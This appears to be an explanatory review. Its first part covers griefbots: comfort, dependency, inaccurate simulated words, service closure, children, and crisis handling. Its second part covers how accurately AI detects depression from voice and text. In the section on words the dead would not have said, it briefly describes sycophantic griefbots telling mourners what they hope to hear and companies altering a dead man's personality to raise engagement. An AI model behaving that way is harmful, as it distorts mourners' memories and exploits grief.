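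*Non-death loss and GenAI* distinguishes these generative systems from retrieval systems, which can only play back existing material. Unlike a retrieval system, a generative one can comfort a widow about something that happened last week. But her late husband's messages won't contain the reply, so the model has to fill the gap from its general training, based on how other people write. The ability to produce new replies makes a griefbot feel present, but it also allows the griefbot to misrepresent him.

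A son and a widow who each use a chatbot to simulate the same dead man may get plausible but very different versions of him. In NYU Tandon's *Looking for closure, a grandson built a ghost in the machine*, Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the university's Center for Responsible AI, says each user needs a separate bot so that private information doesn't leak from one user to another. She adds that the way a builder combines data from several sources can be quite arbitrary, and that the same process a day later might yield "an entirely different result".

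Some mourners build simpler versions. One interviewee, a software engineer, trained a chatbot on conversations with his late father. Others used Project December, which is built on early GPT models and lets users set up a simulated personality themselves.

### The comfort people report, and the theory behind it

In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 bereaved adults try two kinds of griefbot for about 20 minutes each. One spoke as the dead person ("I remember when we went to the beach"), and the other spoke about the dead person, like a family archivist. Both ran on GPT-4 and used a description from the participant instead of a store of messages. A researcher read every reply before passing it on, so answers took 60 to 90 seconds.

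Participants were mostly positive, and most often felt close to the dead person when the bot spoke in the first person. One woman said she was getting "the closure I needed so bad". Another remembered that her grandmother had promised to visit her after death, thanked the bot for keeping the promise and asked it to come again. In the earlier interviews, a man whose father had been distant found it cathartic to have a conversation they had never managed in life. *Remember You* quotes a user who felt the dead woman was forgiving her.

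A griefbot might plausibly help people work through unresolved conflict with the person who died. *The Role of Unfinished Business*, a survey of bereaved people, found that such conflict predicted more severe grief three months later. Grief therapists already ask clients to write letters to the dead or imagine talking with them, and a griefbot does something similar, except that it replies. The survey didn't test whether a simulated reconciliation resolves a real conflict.

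The theory of continuing bonds holds that most people keep an emotional relationship with the dead, that this can be healthy, and that mourning changes the relationship instead of ending it. Many grief treatments assume instead that a mourner has to detach from the dead and move on. According to the theory, wanting to talk to the dead is not a sign that grief has gone wrong. A woman may still ask herself what her mother would say, for example, and find that it steadies her. Scientific American's *How AI Is Transforming the Grieving Process* presents griefbots as a more literal version of these imagined conversations, which people have always had.

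Lindemann (2022), in *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’*, accepts that mourners keep a bond with the dead but denies that a griefbot sustains the right kind. In ordinary grief, she argues, a relationship between two people becomes the mourner's inner sense of the dead person, which nobody can take away. With a griefbot, part of the bond stays outside the mourner, in a product, and she calls this a continuing pseudo-bond.

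The disagreement is about whether the bereaved person's bond ends up with the bot or with the memory of the person who died. The man who simulated his fiancée eight years after her death gave an account that fits the more hopeful view. He said he used the bot to refresh his memory so that he could connect with the memory, not with the bot. Lindemann's objection loses much of its force if most people use griefbots as he did, but not if they come to feel that the person they lost is in the app.

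### Dependency and interrupted mourning

Lindemann argues that the more easily a widow can turn to a griefbot to relieve a surge of grief, the less practice she gets at bearing grief by herself, until she feels that she can't manage without the bot. Messages in her husband's style also make it easy to act as if he were not quite gone. She knows that he is dead, but she can put off learning to live without him. Lindemann suggests that for some people, grief that would have eased may then become prolonged grief disorder. A company that earns money from griefbot subscriptions or advertising has little reason to interrupt this.

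Each step is plausible, but Lindemann acknowledged that she had no empirical evidence for the effect on grief. Many users share the fear. One participant in the study by Manning and colleagues preferred the first-person bot but worried that she would come to rely on the voice. Another thought her brother could become addicted to asking a griefbot why the person had died. Manning and colleagues observed that people usually worried more about others than about themselves. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* reports interviews with 25 people in the Chinese province of Guangdong, 23 of them bereaved. The interviewees expected griefbots to bring comfort but also to keep some mourners stuck in the past, and they attributed both effects to the sense that the dead person was still there. Several wanted time limits. However, these were only expectations,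 and the fear may be wrong even though many people share it.

Two pieces of evidence come closer to measuring the harm. *Non-death loss and GenAI* summarises research by Kawashima, Kempe and Koga in which bereaved people with a stronger desire for a digital bond with the dead had more symptoms of prolonged grief about five months later. But the researchers measured the desire, not griefbot use, and severe grief could have caused the desire. In *Prolonged grief symptoms and lingering attachment predict approach behavior toward the deceased*, Eisma, de Lang and colleagues (2025) showed 72 bereaved adults pictures of the person they had lost and tracked what they chose to look at. Those with worse symptoms of prolonged grief were more strongly drawn to the dead person.

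This can mislead anyone who compares griefbot users with other mourners. If people in the most severe grief are the most likely to want a griefbot, users will look worse off even if the bots have no effect. Only an experiment that assigns griefbots at random could separate the effect of the bots from the severity of the users' grief. *The Sound of Grief*, a discussion of recreated voices, warns that such experiments may be ethically delicate and proposes anonymous surveys as a start, along with ways to identify fragile mourners beforehand. *Mental Health Professionals' Views on Artificial Intelligence as an Aide for Children* (Yockel, Sleiman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the psychological impact of talking to griefbots had yet to be tested empirically.

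Researchers tested a different kind of grief technology, an app called My Grief, in a randomised trial. Access to the app made no significant difference to depressive symptoms over three months, compared with a waiting list. *A 1‐year follow‐up of the My Grief app for prolonged grief* reports small to moderate falls in prolonged grief and post-traumatic stress over the following year, but these are relative to users' own starting scores, and grief tends to ease with time anyway. The trial shows that researchers can study bereaved people under controlled conditions, but not how a simulated husband would affect them.

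Some evidence on how long people use these tools is mildly reassuring. In an Undark opinion piece (2024), Xygkou said that most of her ten interviewees talked to their chatbots for less than a year, to get through the most intense stage of grief. Manning and colleagues saw their participants only once, in a supervised session. Ten of the 16 had chosen a grandparent, none had chosen a spouse or a child, and only two of the deaths had happened within the past year. These sessions can't settle what would happen to the kind of person Lindemann's argument is mainly about, such as a widow in her second month of grief with a griefbot on her phone day and night.

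### Words the dead would not have said

Unlike dependency, wrong words are a harm that users have actually experienced. One man in the study by Manning and colleagues was talking to a simulation of his stepfather when it used a greeting his stepfather would never have used. The simulation had the facts of the stepfather's life right, but the man could not get back into the conversation because "that's not him anymore". A woman heard a simulation of her grandmother use Spanish endearments that her grandmother didn't use, but she didn't take it too seriously. Most of the harms that users reported from experience in these studies were similarly minor, such as a broken illusion, a nonsensical answer, or some frustration or unease.

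Mistakes that nobody notices may be worse. Participants judged the bots much more by whether a reply felt right than by whether it was accurate. One recalled being asked whether she was taking care of her own heart and not just everyone else's, and wondered where the question had come from. It very likely wasn't based on anything specific to her, since a language model can produce tender and perceptive sentences about anybody. People who want to hear from someone also do much to make the bot convincing to themselves. Xygkou and colleagues found that mourners sometimes explained odd replies as quirks of the dead person.

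This is harmless enough when the bot says something kind. But a griefbot can also grant forgiveness, take sides in a quarrel over a will, or approve of a decision the dead man would have hated. A sycophantic model tends to give the answer the user hopes for, and no one can check that answer with him. Lindemann describes a commercial version of the problem, which she takes from the philosophers Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi: a company might make a shy man's griefbot more outgoing so that users talk to it for longer. His family would gradually remember him as more outgoing than he was.

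### When the service closes

A mourner can lose a griefbot when the company behind it goes bankrupt, raises its prices or replaces the underlying model. Lindemann's distinction between inner and outer bonds explains why this could feel like a second bereavement. If the mourner has relied on the bot for part of the relationship, she loses that part along with the bot. A backup of the dead person's messages might not restore the same bot, since, as Stoyanovich warned, the same process can produce a different result the next day.

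For now this is mainly a feared harm. The closest case in the interviews is the man whose Replika turned cold and incoherent. He said he was frustrated because he had wanted to talk to it and instead had to deal with technical faults. His Replika was a friend and did not resemble his stepfather. Xygkou and colleagues thought that a similar fault could set off an emotional crisis in a more dependent user and that developers should prepare for such emergencies. *Non-death loss and GenAI* calls for plans for the end of a service and a ban on business models that reward prolonged dependency. These proposals concern bots that imitate living people with dementia, but the reasons for them apply at least as well to bots that imitate the dead.

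### Bereaved children

Children may find it harder than adults to remember that the voice is a simulation. Yockel and colleagues surveyed 294 people who work with bereaved children, including psychologists, psychiatric nurses and child life specialists, who support children through illness and loss. Of those surveyed, 93.2% thought that talking to an AI likeness of a dead parent could help a grieving child, as long as the parent had given permission and helped to shape it.

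Their answers changed when the question became more specific. Asked when they would introduce such a tool to a child whose parent had cancer, 49% said that it should not be available. The other 51% would introduce it while the parent was alive, at diagnosis, during treatment or in hospice care. None chose to wait until after the death, when most people would first think of a griefbot. Asked who should control it, 62.6% accepted the surviving caregiver and 59.2% health professionals, but only 11.2% accepted a private company.

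The survey has weaknesses. It was online for about 48 hours and offered a $10 reward, the researchers had limited means of checking that respondents really were professionals, and they gave assistants such as Siri and Alexa as examples of AI. More importantly, the respondents were saying what they thought might happen, not reporting on children they had watched using griefbots. Still, the conditions they set are sensible, and one father in the earlier interviews, the engineer who simulated his own father, had arrived at similar conditions by himself. On special days, he lets his elder daughter talk to the simulation of her grandfather, whom she never met. She then brings him the questions it can't answer, and he explains.

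### Stepping out of the role

If the widow said the same sentence, "I just want to be with you again," to a griefbot of her husband, the reply that sounds most like him may well be "I want that too," which is also the most dangerous one it could give. Unlike a general chatbot that fails by missing the suicide risk, a griefbot could give this reply because it is imitating him as intended.

The chatbot would have to ask her what she means and, if she is in danger, bring in someone who can help. If it stops playing her husband to do so, she sees him vanish mid-conversation and a safety notice take his place, at about the worst possible moment. If it stays in the role and has him beg her to call a crisis line, she may be more willing to listen. But the company is then using his authority for words he never said, and the chatbot is still pretending that he is there for her to join.

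A designer could have a separate voice, which the widow has known from the start, deliver the warning, but the experience of Manning and colleagues suggests that this is harder than it sounds. Their third-person bot introduced itself as someone speaking about the dead, yet several participants immediately began calling it "grandma" or "grandpa". One man did notice the introduction and was uncomfortable hearing from a stranger who claimed to represent his grandfather.

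Griefbots also add another possible meaning when a bereaved person talks about being with someone who has died. A woman in Guangdong imagined a bereaved parent telling people, "I'm going home to be with my child", and thought that they would find it bizarre. The parent would mean only that the griefbot was at home. A chatbot, doctor or neighbour who heard this would have another innocent explanation to consider, and so more reason to ask what the parent meant.

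*Non-death loss and GenAI* recommends that developers build in triggers that bring in a clinician, again for bots of living people. In the study by Manning and colleagues, the safeguards were human: a facilitator stayed on camera throughout, and the operator could stop a harmful reply before the participant saw it. The operator rarely needed to change much, but the conversations lasted 20 minutes and the participants had said beforehand that they felt ready. Their study did not test how a griefbot would answer the widow without anyone monitoring it.

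## How accurately can AI detect depression?

The best-tested voice detectors flag about seven in ten people who score high on a depression questionnaire, and correctly clear about seven in ten of those who don't. Text detectors often report better figures, but many were trained on labels that didn't come from a clinician or a questionnaire. In a group where one person in ten is depressed, a detector as accurate as the voice systems would raise more than three false alarms for every correct flag.

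### How developers build a detector

Developers first collect speech or writing. The product Kintsugi Voice analyses the sound of speech and ignores the words. For *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (2025), Mazur, Costantino and colleagues collected speech to train and test it. They recruited adults through social media, paid them $5 each and recorded at least 25 seconds of their answers to "How was your day?" For *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (2025), Karlin, Henry and colleagues used phone calls between members of a US health plan and their case managers.

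Both teams labeled a sample as depression if the speaker scored 10 or more on a questionnaire, the PHQ-9 for Kintsugi and the PHQ-8 for the phone calls. The case managers had read the questions aloud during the calls, so Karlin and colleagues covered those passages with noise and cut them from the transcripts so that the model couldn't pick up the answers directly.

The next step is to turn each sample into numbers. Older systems measure features that researchers chose in advance, such as the length of pauses, the variation in pitch, or how often someone writes "I" or a sad word. Newer ones pass the recording or transcript through a neural network trained on a large amount of speech or text, and use the numbers it produces. Training then links patterns in those numbers to the labels.

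A developer can ask a large language model to look for signs of depression without training it for the task. In *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 Mini transcripts in which people described their previous day and some recent good and bad experiences. They asked the model whether there were signs of a disorder and allowed only a yes or no answer. This method is quick to set up, but it produces no score, so the developer can't adjust the cutoff for a yes.

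Most other detectors do produce a score, so someone has to choose a threshold. The table shows how the threshold affects the results when a hypothetical detector, about as accurate as the voice systems, screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed. The calculation assumes that the scores of depressed and non-depressed people form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Depressed people flagged | Depressed people missed | False alarms |
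|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 50 | 105 |
| Middle | 72 | 28 | 248 |
| Low | 90 | 10 | 483 |

As the threshold is lowered, each additional depressed person found comes with more false alarms. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one finds 22 more depressed people and adds 143 false alarms, while moving from the middle to the low one finds 18 more and adds 235. A clinic that follows up each flag with a short conversation might accept the low threshold, but one that refers every flagged patient to a psychiatrist with a six-month waiting list probably couldn't.

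Finally, the developer tests the detector on people whose recordings were not used to train it. If recordings of the same man are in both the training data and the test data, a model can match his voice to his label without having learned anything about depression. In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues re-examined 25 studies of depression detection from audio and found that 12 had let test data leak into training, or were at high risk of it. When they put the same speakers in both sets, the sensitivity of a simple classifier rose from 42% to 60%, although it was no better at detecting depression in new speakers.

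### Two large voice studies

Mazur and colleagues trained the Kintsugi model on usable recordings from 10,442 people and tested it on those from another 4,456. Measured against the PHQ-9, the model had a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5%.

Those percentages cover only 3,536 of the people in the test. The model gave each person a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers set two thresholds. A score above 0.5631 produced the output "Signs of Depression Detected", and a score below 0.4449 produced "Signs of Depression Not Detected". The other 920 people, about a fifth of the total, scored in between and got "Further Evaluation Recommended". It's reasonable to withhold a result when a score is inconclusive, but the published figures then describe the model's performance on the easier cases.

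The researchers also excluded 6,574 people whose audio was unusable, so the recordings were cleaner than a clinic could expect. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and owned equity in it.

In the study by Karlin and colleagues, the vendor, Ellipsis Health, refined its model on 1,336 calls and then scored 671 calls from other people without seeing their questionnaire results. The main measure was the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen depressed person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who isn't depressed. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. On those 671 calls, the area was 0.81 at the usual PHQ-8 cutoff of 10 and ranged from 0.79 to 0.85 across the four cutoffs the researchers tried. With the threshold set so that sensitivity and specificity were equal, both were 72%.

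The model also estimated each person's PHQ-8 total, and was off by an average of about four points on a 24-point scale. An error that large can put someone on the wrong side of the cutoff by scoring an 8 as a 12. The model tended to underestimate scores for people with the most severe depression, who were also the rarest in its data.

The 72% figure may be slightly too high, because the part of the model that analysed words used the case manager's side of the conversation as well as the member's. Most of the case managers were licensed mental health providers, and they had heard the questionnaire answers during the same call. Anything they said in response, outside the deleted passages, could have given the model a clue. Karlin and colleagues acknowledge that errors in separating the two speakers also affected the removal of the questionnaire, but they did not estimate how much this mattered.

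Still, two companies using different recordings, methods and participants arrived at nearly the same accuracy, which makes a fluke unlikely. The wider literature is less consistent. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 105 studies. Many teams had tried several algorithms, so the reviewers pooled each team's best and worst results separately. The best results averaged 84% sensitivity and 83% specificity, and the worst averaged 63% and 60%. Picking the best of several algorithms tends to overstate how well it will work on new patients, so the true figures probably lie somewhere in between. The reviewers rated almost half of the studies as having a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and concluded that speech analysis was not ready for use by itself.

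Sha and colleagues got less encouraging results. They tested several kinds of model on recordings from US specialty clinics, using different speakers for training and testing, and the models did little better than chance. But only 100 people in that dataset had depression, while the Kintsugi model was trained on more than 10,000 recordings, nearly half of them from people with high depression scores. The negative result is good evidence that the acoustic features popular in small studies don't carry over easily to ordinary recordings, but weaker evidence that the voice contains no signs of depression.

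### Screening a thousand people

Suppose a clinic uses Kintsugi's tool on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would score 10 or more on the PHQ-9. The middle column below applies the published accuracy to all 1,000. The right-hand column assumes that a fifth of patients get no result, as in the study, and that this is equally likely for high and low scorers.

| | Everyone gets a verdict | A fifth get no verdict |
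|---|---|---|
| High scorers flagged | 71 | 57 |
| High scorers cleared | 29 | 23 |
| High scorers left uncertain | 0 | 20 |
| Low scorers flagged | 239 | 191 |
| Low scorers cleared | 661 | 529 |
| Low scorers left uncertain | 0 | 180 |

In both columns, only about 23% of the flags are correct. Mazur and colleagues reported a positive predictive value of 69%, but just over 45% of their participants had high scores, perhaps because depressed people are more willing to join a study about depression. Depression is rarer in the clinic, so a larger share of the flags there are wrong.

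When the tool is uncertain about a patient, Mazur and colleagues intend it to defer to a clinician, who would decide whether to screen the patient formally. The clinic then has 200 people to assess in addition to the 248 the tool flagged. If it assesses them all, it can find up to 77 of the 100 high scorers. If busy staff assume that patients marked for "further evaluation" are probably fine and don't assess them, 43 of the 100 go unnoticed, many more than one would expect from the published sensitivity.

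### Detecting depression from text

Accuracy figures for detecting depression from text depend heavily on what the researchers counted as depression. In studies of social media posts, they often asked people to read each post and judge whether it sounded depressed. A model trained on those judgements learns to recognise writing that sounds depressed, but some people with depression never write that way, and some people without it often do.

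*AI in the Wild* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combined 67 social media studies published between 2022 and 2025. It measured accuracy as the correlation between the model's predictions and the labels, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The average for 2022 to 2024 was about 0.80, which is very high. But 76.5% of the labels came from human annotation, and only 7.4% came from clinicians' assessments or medical records.

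The correlation also fell as the task came closer to what a clinician would want to know. It was 0.75 for detecting depression in a single post, 0.53 for detecting it in a person, and 0.25 for estimating how severe a person's depression was. Most studies use the first task, so a model can top a research leaderboard while giving a doctor little information about a patient. Tang and colleagues propose that developers also report the model's error in PHQ points, whether its results stay stable over time, and how often clinicians agree with it.

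In *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) were stricter and included only models whose labels came from a clinician's diagnosis or the PHQ-9. They rejected 253 of the 451 papers in the final stage of selection because their labels were weaker. The 15 models they included, from 11 studies, had an average correlation of about 0.61.

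Results varied widely around that average. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly range from 0.14, which is nearly useless, to 0.85. The studies were small, with a median of 110 participants. Sensitivity ranged from 33% to 96%, and the model that reached 96% had a specificity of 25%, so it also flagged three-quarters of the people who weren't depressed.

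In Zhang and colleagues' data, models with clinicians' labels did better than models with questionnaire labels (0.69 against 0.50). Seven of the eight models with clinicians' labels analysed transcribed speech, mostly from interviews, while all seven with questionnaire labels analysed written material such as text messages and social media posts. Zhang and colleagues take the difference in performance as a reason to prefer clinicians' diagnoses, but the interviews may have contained more evidence of depression.

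Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) excluded social media from their review, *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*. Average accuracy was 84% for structured clinical interviews and 70% for conversations with a therapist, although only two studies covered the latter. Their explanation is that direct questions about mood draw out clearer signs. Text detectors may therefore work best when someone has already asked the person how they feel.

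The headline figure in that review, 80% of people correctly classified, can also be misleading. One model it covered analysed emails from cancer patients and was right 92.5% of the time, but it detected only 13% of those with depression. About 97% of the patients were not depressed, so labelling every patient as not depressed would have been more accurate. Fisher and colleagues therefore also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for the studies that reported enough detail. It was 71%, close to the figure for the voice detectors.

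These reviews contain little about recent large language models, which may do better. Zhu and colleagues reported accuracy above 80% for depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, measured against diagnoses from a semi-structured clinical interview. They had 553 interviews and set aside a fifth of the participants for testing, so the accuracy figure comes from roughly 110 people.

### Comparison with the PHQ-9 and with family doctors

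The PHQ-9 has a sensitivity and specificity of about 85%, so in the clinic with 1,000 patients it would find 85 of the 100 depressed people and raise 135 false alarms. Kintsugi would find 71 and raise 239 false alarms. Even this comparison favors Kintsugi, because the PHQ-9 was checked against diagnostic interviews, while Kintsugi was checked against the PHQ-9, which is sometimes wrong.

A rough calculation shows how the errors add up. It assumes that the voice tool agrees with the PHQ-9 questionnaire equally often whether the questionnaire is right or wrong. In a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have depression according to an interview, the PHQ-9 would pick out 85 of the 100. The tool would flag about 61 of those 85 and about 4 of the 15 whom the PHQ-9 missed, for a total of 65. It would also flag about 299 of the other 900 patients, so fewer than one in five flagged patients would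 have depression. The tool could do better if the voice reveals depression that people don't report, but only a comparison with interviews could show that.

Family doctors working without a questionnaire are a lower benchmark. Zhu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 41 studies, covering more than 50,000 patients, in which general practitioners correctly identified 47.3% of people with depression. False positives often outnumbered correct identifications. A voice detector that finds 65 of every 100 people with depression, or even 57, would miss fewer cases than these doctors did, although it might raise more false alarms. Unlike a detector's score, a doctor's judgement also includes some idea of what is wrong and what to do next.

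### What a detector adds to a short questionnaire

A detector designed only to predict a PHQ-9 score will always be less accurate than giving everyone the PHQ-9. The questionnaire takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing. It also records which symptoms the person has, including thoughts of being better off dead, while a voice score such as 0.7 doesn't show them.

The main argument for detectors is that most patients are never given a depression questionnaire. Mazur and colleagues cite estimates that screening happens in fewer than 4% of primary care visits in the United States. In the calls that Karlin and colleagues studied, the PHQ-9 questionnaire took up nearly 20% of the time. A detector could run during a conversation that was already happening, and Karlin and colleagues suggest that case managers could use the minutes saved to build trust or discuss the member's own concerns.

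A clinic could then use AI to choose which patients get the questionnaire. In the clinic with 1,000 patients, staff would give the PHQ-9 to the 248 people whom Kintsugi's tool flagged and the 200 it was unsure about. That would save 552 questionnaires but miss 23 people who would have scored 10 or more. This makes sense for a clinic that would otherwise screen nobody, but one that already gives every patient a form in the waiting room would save some paper and miss those 23 people.

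A more ambitious claim is that AI analysis of speech can correct errors in depression questionnaires, because people play down their symptoms out of shame or exaggerate them to get help. Karlin and colleagues tested this on 42 recordings where the model and the PHQ-8 questionnaire disagreed by at least two levels of severity. Licensed therapists rated the recordings without knowing either score, and their ratings matched the model's about twice as often as the questionnaire's.

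This is interesting but weak evidence. The recordings were a small set chosen for extreme disagreement, and a rating counted as a match if it was within one level. The therapists also heard the same conversations that the model had analysed, with the questionnaire removed. A man who pretends to be cheerful on the phone but admits on the questionnaire that he feels hopeless could mislead the therapists and the model in the same way. A full diagnostic interview with each of the 42 people would have been a better way to settle the disagreements.

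A drawback of running voice analysis in the background is that patients may not know about it. In slides for an FDA advisory committee, Kintsugi described its tool as "invisible to the patient". Someone filling in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire knows what it is for and can explain an answer or decline to give one, but a patient who doesn't know about the voice analysis can't do either.

### Kintsugi's closure and the missing trials

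Kintsugi spent years seeking FDA permission to market its tool as a medical device through the De Novo pathway, which is for lower-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. The company told the advisory committee that it had run a prospective, double-blind study comparing the tool with a clinician's diagnostic interview, a comparison the 2025 paper lacks.

The FDA never ruled on whether Kintsugi's depression-detection tool was accurate enough, because the company ran out of money before the process ended. Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, reported that Kintsugi shut down while waiting for its final submission, after government shutdowns had slowed the review and attempts to raise more funds had failed. According to *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), an article by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, the company had spent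 four years and $16 million on regulatory work and never filed its De Novo request.

In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, her closing statement as founder, Chang announced that the company would release its core work for anyone to use, and most of the technology is now public. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open releases often lack the records of training and safety testing that regulators expect, so another company could not simply take the model through FDA review. An employer or insurer could also try it on people outside any clinic, though Chang thought underuse was the more realistic risk.

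Neither of the large voice studies measured whether detection helped anyone. Mazur and colleagues compared recordings with questionnaires, and Karlin and colleagues analysed old calls, so no patient's care changed because of a score. To measure a benefit, researchers would need to randomly assign clinics to use a detector or carry on as usual, then compare their patients' depression several months later. They would also need to count the people who worried, paid for appointments or started treatment because of a false alarm.

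## Which depressed people do the detectors miss, and why?

A detector can classify most people correctly and still miss most of those with depression. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five language models could detect depression, an anxiety disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or any disorder from transcripts of interviews with 555 adults. The adults had talked about stressful experiences, how they coped and who supported them, but the interviewers did not ask directly about psychiatric symptoms. Clinicians had separately assessed the same people with the SCID, a standard diagnostic interview.

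Accuracy ranged from 49% to 86%, depending on the model and the diagnosis. GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest accuracy, for depression, but only 81 of the 555 people had depression, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 85% of the time.

The Matthews correlation coefficient doesn't reward this trick. To calculate it, researchers multiply the correct flags by the correct clearances, subtract the false alarms multiplied by the misses, and scale the result to lie between −1 and 1. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. The table shows the coefficient for three invented detectors screening the same 555 people.

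| | Depressed people found (of 81) | False alarms | Accuracy | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 0 | 85% | 0 |
| Weak detector | 20 | 17 | 86% | 0.30 |
| Better detector | 57 | 54 | 86% | 0.52 |

The real models' coefficients ranged from 0.16 to 0.38 across all the diagnoses. GPT-4.1 Mini was 86% accurate on depression, and with a coefficient of at most 0.38, it can't have found more than about 35 of the 81 people. The other models were Llama 3, DeepSeek, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may do better.

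### Depressed people who seem to be coping

Each model had to write a short rationale before answering yes or no. Zhu and colleagues counted certain words in GPT-4.1 Mini's rationales and compared the counts for cases it found with those for cases it missed. The table shows the average count per rationale, with statistically significant differences in bold.

| | Symptoms | Impaired functioning | Coping, support or normal functioning |
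|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, found | 3.52 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Anxiety, missed | **4.20** | 0.22 | **1.28** |
| PTSD, found | 4.67 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| PTSD, missed | **6.34** | 0.32 | 1.17 |
| Depression, found | 3.35 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Depression, missed | 3.69 | **0.16** | 1.33 |

When the model missed anxiety or PTSD, its rationales mentioned symptoms more often than when it answered correctly. When it missed anxiety, they also mentioned coping and support more often. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model detected the symptoms but gave them less weight because the person seemed to be coping.

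For depression, the only clear difference was that the rationales for missed cases rarely mentioned impaired functioning. The model apparently tended to detect depression when it had disrupted someone's work or daily life. A depressed man who still goes to work, mows the lawn and has coffee with his wife would then be easy to miss.

Zhu and colleagues warn that a rationale is text the model produced and may not reflect how it reached its answer. The word counts for the missed cases may also include some symptoms that were mentioned only as absent. One rationale, for example, included the statement that there were no clear reports of low mood or hopelessness. Both terms are on the list of symptom words, and the researchers describe no step for excluding symptoms mentioned this way.

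### When the interviewer's questions give the answer away

A detector can also learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the condition. Researchers found one in DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 American interviews that many teams use to build and test depression detectors. A person in another room controls the interviewer, an animated character called Ellie, and chooses what she says from 191 set phrases. The labels come from the PHQ-8.

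In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained one version of each of two kinds of model on only the participant's words and another on only Ellie's. They scored the models by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a number from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores for depressed and non-depressed people. On 35 interviews kept out of training, the versions trained on Ellie's words scored higher, with 0.84 versus 0.72 for one kind of model and 0.88 versus 0.85 for the other.

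Ellie asks some participants whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with depression. If someone says yes, she asks how long ago, whether they still go to therapy and, if not, why they stopped. A model can detect these follow-up questions without seeing any of the answers. When Burdisso and colleagues gave one model only the second half of Ellie's side, where most of these questions appear, it scored 0.84, the same as with the whole interview. With only the first half, it scored 0.60.

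Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, looked for the same problem in ANDROIDS, a collection of Italian interviews. Clinicians had diagnosed 64 of the 116 participants with depression, and the interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible. A model called Longformer scored 0.98 when given only the interviewer's words and 0.79 when given only the participant's. A simpler keyword model scored 0.97 on the interviewer's words and 0.93 on the participant's. It relied on questions about the person's family, work and past week. Perhaps the interviewers spoke a little differently to patients than to healthy volunteers, but the study doesn't establish why the questions predicted depression so well.

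The Italian scores are averages from five rounds of training and validation within the same collection. For DAIC-WOZ, Watawana and colleagues also used a separate test set of 47 interviews. On that set, Longformer scored 0.53 with Ellie's words and 0.68 with the participant's, so the shortcut did not help it there. The keyword model still scored slightly higher with Ellie's words (0.62) than with the participant's (0.59), but both scores were far below the 0.88 and 0.85 it had reached on the interviews used to choose its settings.

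A shortcut based on therapy is likely to fail for depressed people who have never had any. Screening is supposed to find these people, since a patient who is already seeing a therapist doesn't need software to discover the problem. Neither study counted misses by treatment history, so the expected failure is an inference from how the shortcut works. Products could have the same weakness, since the phone-call detector that Karlin and colleagues tested analysed the case manager's words along with the patient's.

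### Labels that leave out undiagnosed people

Social media datasets can also label depressed people as not depressed if they haven't mentioned a diagnosis. In one widely used dataset from eRisk, a series of research competitions, the depressed group consists of Reddit users who had clearly stated that they had a diagnosis, for example by writing "I was diagnosed with depression." Writing "I think I have depression" wasn't enough. The comparison group included random users and some people who posted in a depression forum without mentioning a diagnosis.

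Some people in the comparison group almost certainly had depression. A model trained on this data learns to classify them as not depressed, and the test counts that answer as correct. The reported sensitivity therefore covers only people who had seen a clinician, received a diagnosis and been willing to write about it in public. If the model fails to detect someone who was too ashamed to tell anyone, the figure does not include that error.

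In *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, Bleuze, Fort and colleagues reviewed 201 studies published from 2019 to 2024, most of them about depression. Two-thirds used social media posts. In 68%, the researchers identified the condition by their own method or did not explain how they identified it. Only 8.5% specified that trained clinicians had provided the labels.

Wording also causes errors. "I'm fine, I just haven't slept since March" could mislead a model that interprets text literally. Northeastern University's *Key biases in AI models used for detecting depression on social media* describes a review of 47 studies, only 23% of which clearly explained how they handled negation and sarcasm.

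### Men and women

All five models in the study by Zhu and colleagues were more accurate about depression in men than in women. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, was right about 91% of the men and 82% of the women. A gap like this could appear even if a model missed the same share of depressed men and depressed women, because depression is more common among women. The paper doesn't report how many of the 81 depressed people were women, but suppose 56 were women and 25 were men. A model that always answered "no" would then be right about 91% of the men and 80% of the women, while missing every depressed person. To compare misses, researchers need to report sensitivity, the share of depressed people a model detects, for each sex.

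Otani, Aguiar and colleagues (2026), in *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages*, trained seven models on the sound of voice messages from 86 Brazilian Portuguese speakers, only 19 of whom were men, and tested them on 74 others. On messages in which people described their past week, the model that performed best on women detected depression in 14 of 15 depressed women (93%) but only 12 of 16 depressed men (75%). It also wrongly flagged a quarter of the healthy men and about a tenth of the healthy women.

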